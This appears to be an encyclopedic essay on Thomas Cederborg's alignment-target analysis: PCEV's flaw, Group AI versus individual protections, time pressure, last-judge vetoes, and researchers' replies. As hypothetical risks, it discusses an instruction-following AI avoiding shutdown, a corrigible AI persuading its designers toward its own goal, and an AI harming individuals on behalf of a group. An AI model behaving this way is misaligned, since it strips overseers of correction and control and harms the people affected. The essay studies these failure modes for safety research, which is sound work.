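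A third proposal keeps the random dictator but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, changes that make nobody worse off. This rules out torturing heretics, but according to Cederborg it also rules out everything else. Two people are enough to block every option if one would rather have no AI than one that neglects its duty to punish heretics, and the other is a heretic who refuses to be punished. Whatever the AI does, at least one of them is worse off than before.

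This holds only if people's views about each other count in full. Economists who recommend a policy as a Pareto improvement don't usually ask whether it upsets people who want their neighbours to burn in hell. If the designers ignored such preferences too, some options might remain. But then they would be deciding which preferences about other people the AI should respect, which is also the purpose of Cederborg's filter.

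### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg uses the term Group AI for any AI that can be described as doing what a group wants. The term covers every version of CEV, as well as the majority-vote AI that Elon Musk once advocated in a tweet. To show that no Group AI can have SPADI, Cederborg describes a man called Dave who likes to crack his knuckles.

Dave wants to remain someone who enjoys this. Billions of other people would like him to stop enjoying it, and the AI can change him without side effects. Everyone agrees on everything else, including that the group as a whole wants Dave changed. Nobody has views about individual autonomy or about whether an AI should follow the group. A Group AI must therefore change Dave, because the group wants it to. But an AI with SPADI must leave him alone, since he objects and the change serves no other purpose, so no Group AI can have SPADI.

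The argument works if "meaningful influence" amounts to a veto in a case like this. On a weaker reading, an AI could give Dave's wishes about himself a million times the weight of anyone else's and still change him, because billions of people want it to. Cederborg evidently intends the stronger reading, and on that reading the two ideas conflict. A group might want its AI to respect individual rights, and the AI would then leave Dave alone, but only for as long as the group wanted it to.

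Many people will still feel that an AI that tortures individuals must have misunderstood what humanity wants, which Cederborg attributes to treating humanity as if it were a person. A person already has wishes for an AI to extrapolate and can object to the result. Humanity has no wishes until someone chooses a rule for settling disagreements, and different rules produce completely different wishes. There is also no collective mind to complain that PCEV has misrepresented it. Cederborg compares humanity and its members to a person and their cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living body behind, an AI that serves him will kill all his cells, and this doesn't mean it has misunderstood him.

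The contrast is less sharp than Cederborg makes it. A commenter on the 2023 post doubted that most individuals have a single extrapolated volition either, because their own wishes conflict and something has to resolve the contradictions. For a person torn between ambition and family, different methods of resolving them might produce quite different results. Still, a person can usually look at the result and protest, which humanity can't do with one voice.

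### From no influence to harm

Cederborg concludes that a Group AI would, on average over the ways it might turn out, be bad for nearly any individual. Steve has no influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts, so he has no reason to expect it to want to help him rather than hurt him. And a superintelligence that wanted to hurt Steve would find a way, even if he cared only about other people.

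This does not follow from the knuckle-cracking case, in which the only harm to Dave is losing a habit. Steve also has some evidence, even though he has no influence. A newborn baby has no influence over what its parents want for it, but it usually does better with them than without them. Steve knows that most people wish strangers mildly well, and he should give that some weight.

Cederborg's best answer is that the average attitude may not matter, because a reasonable-sounding rule can give control to the least typical people. PCEV and the variance method both do this, but they don't show that every rule does. For example, Yudkowsky's original idea was that the AI should leave alone matters people don't agree on. An AI that acted only with the agreement of 95% of humanity would still lack SPADI and would still change Dave, but neither Bob nor a small group of fanatics could direct it. It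 would torture people only if nearly everyone agreed that they deserved it. That might happen to a sufficiently hated minority, and with stakes this high even a small chance could outweigh a great deal of good. But Cederborg doesn't estimate that chance, so the claim about expected harm is a reason for caution but hasn't been established.

The chance depends partly on whether hatred survives extrapolation. The commenter who doubted that individuals have a single volition also guessed that no human being would turn out to be a fanatic of this kind. On this view, people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would change their minds if they thought about it for long enough. Cederborg replied that taking religion out of the population would not help, because PCEV would still give the most influence to whoever remained most determined to hurt others. He also pointed out that the flaw had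 gone unnoticed for years, so failing to find a similar one in another Group AI would not show that it was safe.

Cederborg is right that the incentive exists whatever people turn out to be like, but it has an effect only if some of them want to hurt others. If extrapolation removed every such wish, *p* would be zero and the heretics would have no reason to concede anything. The commenter offers this as a guess, but the designers of a PCEV would have to be nearly certain before they switched the AI on.

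## The case for analysing alignment targets now, and the replies to it

PCEV was on a public web page for years before anyone described its flaw. Cederborg concluded that other reasonable-sounding proposals may have unnoticed flaws that are just as serious, and in most of his later posts he argues that someone should be looking for them. He calls this work Alignment Target Analysis (ATA). An analyst asks what would happen if a project succeeded in giving a Sovereign AI a proposed goal.

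### What the analysis covers

ATA assumes that an AI will hit its target, so it does nothing about one that misses. Suppose a team builds an AI to shut down rival projects, loses control of it, and everyone dies. ATA couldn't have helped, because the team's goal wasn't the problem. It also couldn't help if the AI worked perfectly and its owner used it to do terrible things. ATA is for cases where the goal itself is the danger. For example, an AI with the goal of reducing suffering might achieve it by ending all life, and better engineering would make that outcome more likely.

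Some projects are dangerous whether they fail or succeed. Cederborg imagines a developer who sets out to build PCEV with today's methods and would instead produce an AI that ignores his intentions and kills everyone. A critic could warn him either that he will fail or that success would be even worse. The second warning is useful even if success is impossible, since the developer is only going ahead because he thinks he might succeed. Similarly, someone can warn a group of revolutionaries that ISIS would seize power if the government fell, without first working out whether they are strong enough to topple it. People who disagree about how hard AI alignment is can therefore still do ATA together. But they need a fairly specific proposal to analyse, so they can't do this if a team keeps its goal vague or secret.

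### Reducing risk without a good target

Cederborg tries to show that particular alignment targets are dangerous, without claiming to know of a safe one. He compares this to finding a landmine at a specific spot. Knowing where one mine is helps even if nobody knows a safe path.

Cederborg cites PCEV as evidence that analysing alignment targets works. He thinks describing PCEV's flaw removed most of the risk that someone would build it. That is probably true, but the risk may have been small to begin with, since nobody was close to building PCEV.

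An analyst can also look for a feature that every safe design must have, then reject any proposal that clearly lacks it. Cederborg tried this in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024). Some alignment researchers hope to define safety in terms of "membranes" or "boundaries", which separate an agent from the rest of the world. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* gives the examples of a bacterium, which dies if its membrane fails, and a human mind, which has to keep out manipulation. An AI that respected everyone's membrane might be safe without knowing what anyone wants.

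Cederborg objects that a clever AI could hurt Steve without crossing his membrane, by creating minds whose fate would distress him. Forbidding the AI to use information from inside the membrane wouldn't prevent this, since an acquaintance might know Steve well enough to know which minds to create. Designers could block this method, but an AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find others they had missed, so they have to prevent the AI from wanting to hurt him. Cederborg doesn't offer a membrane that does this. He later applied the idea to alignment targets, where he considers it necessary to have SPADI, each person's influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

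### Why the work might not be able to wait

Many safety plans leave the choice of target until later. They begin with a limited AI that follows instructions and can halt rival AI projects. Its controllers could then take as long as they liked to decide what goal to give a Sovereign AI. Cederborg first argued against relying on this in *Making progress on the "what alignment target should be aimed at?" question, is urgent* (2023), and made the case more fully in a September 2024 post with Chi Nguyen. Nguyen mostly helped to make his ideas clearer. She notes in the post that she hasn't thought deeply about many of the points, disagrees with some details and isn't sure what she would endorse on reflection.

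Cederborg and Nguyen see two problems with the plan. An AI that reliably shuts down every bad AI project needs a definition of "bad", and whoever writes that definition has already made many of the choices that were supposed to wait. If the AI leaves those choices to people, they can choose wrongly. They may also rush, even with no competitors left, because they fear losing power to each other. Cederborg calls this internal time pressure.

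In one of his scenarios, a global electorate controls the limited AI, and launching a Sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. The two proposals differ in whether animals' wishes count. Voters expect one to protect ecosystems and the other to end animal suffering, even if that means destroying every ecosystem on Earth. The debate is entirely about this difference, but both proposals settle disagreements by the same method, which has a flaw that would make either of them a catastrophe.

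Suppose (the numbers are made up) that one proposal has 70% support and is losing a percentage point a year. Its supporters have a little over three years left to launch it. They know it might have a hidden flaw, but nobody has found one, and if they wait they may lose their chance for good, so they might well go ahead. If somebody had found the flaw by then, fewer than four voters in a hundred would have to change their minds to block the launch.

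But the pressure in this scenario is weaker than Cederborg suggests. When the first proposal drops below two thirds, its rival has only one third, and at the same rate would need another 33 years to reach two thirds. Neither side could launch anything during those decades, and people could use the time to look for flaws. A simple majority rule would create much more pressure, because one side would gain the power to launch as soon as the other lost it. Cederborg acknowledged in his 2023 post that rival factions might block each other for a long time, but he pointed out that nobody can know how long.

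The same post describes a gentler pressure. In its scenario, the limited AI has ended disease and poverty and all politicians are honest, but people still suffer from addiction, bullying and abusive relationships. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as addiction and what anyone should do about it, so an AI that has not yet been given its values can't be trusted to deal with it. Voters might choose a target simply because they were tired of waiting for help.

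In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024), Cederborg says he describes such scenarios in detail to show that at least one path leads from a successful limited AI to a Sovereign AI that nobody has properly examined. One plausible path is enough to refute the claim that there will certainly be time to analyse alignment targets, but it doesn't show how likely a rush is.

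### Safeguards, augmented humans and AI assistants

Yudkowsky's proposal for CEV includes a possible safeguard called a "last judge", an extrapolated version of some person who would look at what the AI was about to do and could veto it. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), Cederborg lists ways this could fail. The veto might not work, or a reckless team might remove it. A careful team might decide after repeated vetoes that the safeguard was broken and disable it, especially if a rival was about to launch something worse.

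He also describes a stranger failure, in which the extrapolation starts from something subtly different from the person. The resulting judge knows it doesn't really come from a human, so it feels it has no right to veto anything humans have started and approves a terrible outcome. This case is far-fetched, but the ordinary failures are enough to support his conclusion that a veto makes a bad target less dangerous without making it safe. He compares the veto to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless.

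Corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction, is a more ambitious safeguard. In *Corrigibility could make things worse* (2024), Cederborg imagines designers who forbid their AI to manipulate them but allow it to explain things. This works for a limited AI that isn't aiming at any particular future, so the designers trust the same method with an AI whose goal, like CEV, does imply one. The AI explains that future so persuasively that the designers come to see it as their duty to bring it about, and they still feel this way after the AI tells them what has happened.

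Max Harms, who had just published a series of posts on corrigibility, was at first confused by the idea of a corrigible AI with an outcome to promote. After Cederborg explained it, Harms agreed that a technique might rely on assumptions that are true for one kind of AI but false for another. Another commenter thought the example showed only that the AI wasn't corrigible enough. Cederborg's view is milder than his title suggests. He guesses that, if corrigibility is feasible, progress on it would on balance make outcomes worse than extinction less likely.

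Some people hope to leave the analysis of alignment targets to augmented humans, whose intelligence has been raised by technology. Cederborg replies that building an AI and foreseeing where its goal would lead are different skills, just as putting a man on the moon is different from predicting how the project would affect society. A small group of augmented people might also be worse at this analysis than the best of several billion ordinary ones.

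They could also come under internal time pressure. In his scenario, a group augments itself in stages, and the newest generation realises that the latest stage has changed its values. The others could find out at any time and take away its vote, so it has a reason to launch a Sovereign AI quickly. Since its members are the cleverest people around, they may be able to convince everyone else that waiting is dangerous.

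Cederborg and Nguyen thought in 2024 that AI assistants were better at short tasks with plenty of data than at conceptual work, which is out of date now that AI systems do original research in mathematics. Cederborg's other argument, set out in the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, doesn't depend on how capable the assistant is. An assistant that is supposed to work out what humanity wants needs a rule for combining the wishes of people who disagree, including about which rule to use. Nobody can find the correct rule through intelligence alone, so somebody has to choose one. If the designers have already chosen, they have done the hard part of ATA themselves, and otherwise the assistant has no standard by which the outcome of PCEV counts as a mistake.

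This is a good reason not to let an assistant choose the target, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could help find flaws. An assistant could work out that PCEV gives power to the most hateful people, as Cederborg did, and leave humans to decide whether that is acceptable. He accepts that assistants might be very useful for this. He worries that nobody can count on it, partly because an assistant's explanations might turn into persuasion without anyone, including the assistant, noticing.

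### Objections from other researchers

Seth Herd, who works on the alignment of AIs that follow instructions, agreed in a comment on the January 2025 post that people should analyse targets long before using them, but he thought Cederborg was analysing the wrong ones. He argued that developers will probably make their first truly general AIs follow instructions, because this is easier and because they would rather have an AI that serves their own goals than everyone's. Hardly anyone is studying that target, he said, and it may have flaws. For example, an AI has to put new instructions ahead of old ones, or it would stop responding to new ones. Such an AI might then avoid being shut down, because it can't receive new instructions when it is off.

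Cederborg replied that an AI of this kind doesn't stop anyone from building a Sovereign AI later, and that the usual plan for CEV starts with a limited AI. The builders also might not be the ones who decide. If the UN Security Council controlled the limited AI, its five permanent members might agree on a target and then rush to launch it before a new political movement could take over one of them and gain a veto.

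Herd accepted most of this, though he considered an international pause on AI too unlikely to plan for. He also agreed that it wouldn't be safe to rely on an instruction-following AI to align its more powerful successors. Their remaining disagreement is about priorities. Herd has the better case on what the next researcher should work on, since a flaw in instruction-following would do its damage first and might prevent anyone from ever choosing a target for a Sovereign AI. But Cederborg's minimum claim is only that at least one person should work on his problem full time, and Herd's argument doesn't refute that.

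Cederborg sometimes goes further, inferring from the lack of interest in ATA that many people must be confident it is safe to do without it, and he asks them to publish their reasons. Herd's comments suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a researcher can consider the present situation dangerous and still think other dangers come first.

Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on the September 2024 post, objected that building a Sovereign AI will always be too dangerous. He would prefer something like CERN, where scientists use powerful AI for research in secure laboratories and nobody deploys it in the economy. Cederborg answered that ATA would be useful even if this is right, because it could persuade a team to abandon a Sovereign AI project. Opponents and supporters of Sovereign AI can look for flaws together, just as people who disagree bitterly about pandemic lockdowns can still develop a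 vaccine together.

Charbel-Raphaël could have extended his objection to a method that Cederborg and Nguyen suggest ATA could use, which is to propose a target, wait for someone to find a critical flaw, adjust the target and repeat. After enough rounds, this would produce a target that nobody can fault, and Cederborg himself says people are most tempted to launch at that point. Someone who opposes every Sovereign AI would therefore have reason to support looking for flaws but not fixing them.

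Another commenter doubted that governments and armed forces would ever irreversibly hand over power to an AI, even one they believed shared their values. Cederborg hopes they would be this sceptical, but he worries about the case where they are short of time and have a proposal with no known flaws.

A member of Orthogonal, an alignment research group, disputed the claim that nobody works on analysing alignment targets. Orthogonal designs mathematical versions of CEV for a single person or a small group. The commenter didn't see the small group as a problem, arguing that if its members want everyone's values satisfied, an AI that serves them will satisfy everyone's values. Cederborg agreed that designing targets can teach people to notice flaws in them, but he thought that Orthogonal's published work was mostly about how to hit a target, and that such work is no substitute for looking for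 dangerous targets.

In January 2025 he addressed a similar proposal, that an extrapolated person, Tim, should choose how the AI combines everyone's wishes. He argued that if the choice has to be a Group AI, even a wise and kind Tim can't protect Steve by finding the "correct" version, because there isn't one. Cederborg allows that Tim could instead be asked to design an AI with SPADI. He has since said that he never gets pushback when he says nobody does ATA full time. That overlooks the Orthogonal exchange and the commenter on governments, who suspected that some people were working on it in secret. But neither named anyone doing the kind of work he meant.

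Another commenter expected real alignment targets to develop from documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Cederborg asked how such a document would distinguish explaining something from changing someone's mind. Suppose Bob asks a factual question, and the AI can predict that a straight answer will transform his whole morality. A slightly vague answer would change it less, but in a different direction, and an honest refusal would leave him severely distressed. Cederborg also asked how the document would define "benefit humanity", since PCEV was an attempt to do exactly that.

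OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, alongside other values such as honesty and harm minimisation. Models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's limits and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

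This fits Herd's prediction well, since a leading developer is aiming for something close to instruction-following, mixed with other values, and not for the combined will of humanity. It also gives some support to the commenter who expected targets to develop from such documents. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A model that has to judge what people value is a step closer to the AIs that Cederborg writes about, though for now human oversight separates it from them. A Sovereign AI built on the same foundation would also need a rule for cases where people want opposite things, because faithfulness to human intent doesn't by itself settle whose intent counts.

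### The posts and their reception

In March 2026, Cederborg's LessWrong profile, ThomasCederborg, listed eight posts, dated from August 2023 to January 2025. Their scores were modest. The highest was 27 points, for the post with Nguyen. The two posts from late 2023 on the urgency of the problem scored 2 points and 1 point and received no comments. The January 2025 post drew the most discussion, with 18 comments, including his own replies. *Corrigibility could make things worse* also appears on the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical work.

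The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Carl Shulman were among those who commented on a draft of the post with Nguyen. Its acknowledgements include a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. Cederborg originally called his October 2024 post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that an act that fails to buy ample time isn't a pivotal act as Yudkowsky defined the term. Cederborg disputed this reading of the definition but changed the title.

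In September 2024 he began posting on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, because he hadn't found many people on LessWrong who wanted to work on ATA. His profile there, also under the name ThomasCederborg, had 19 karma (a score based on other users' votes) in May 2026. On both sites he says he is looking for collaborators, and for a grant or position that would let him work on ATA full time.
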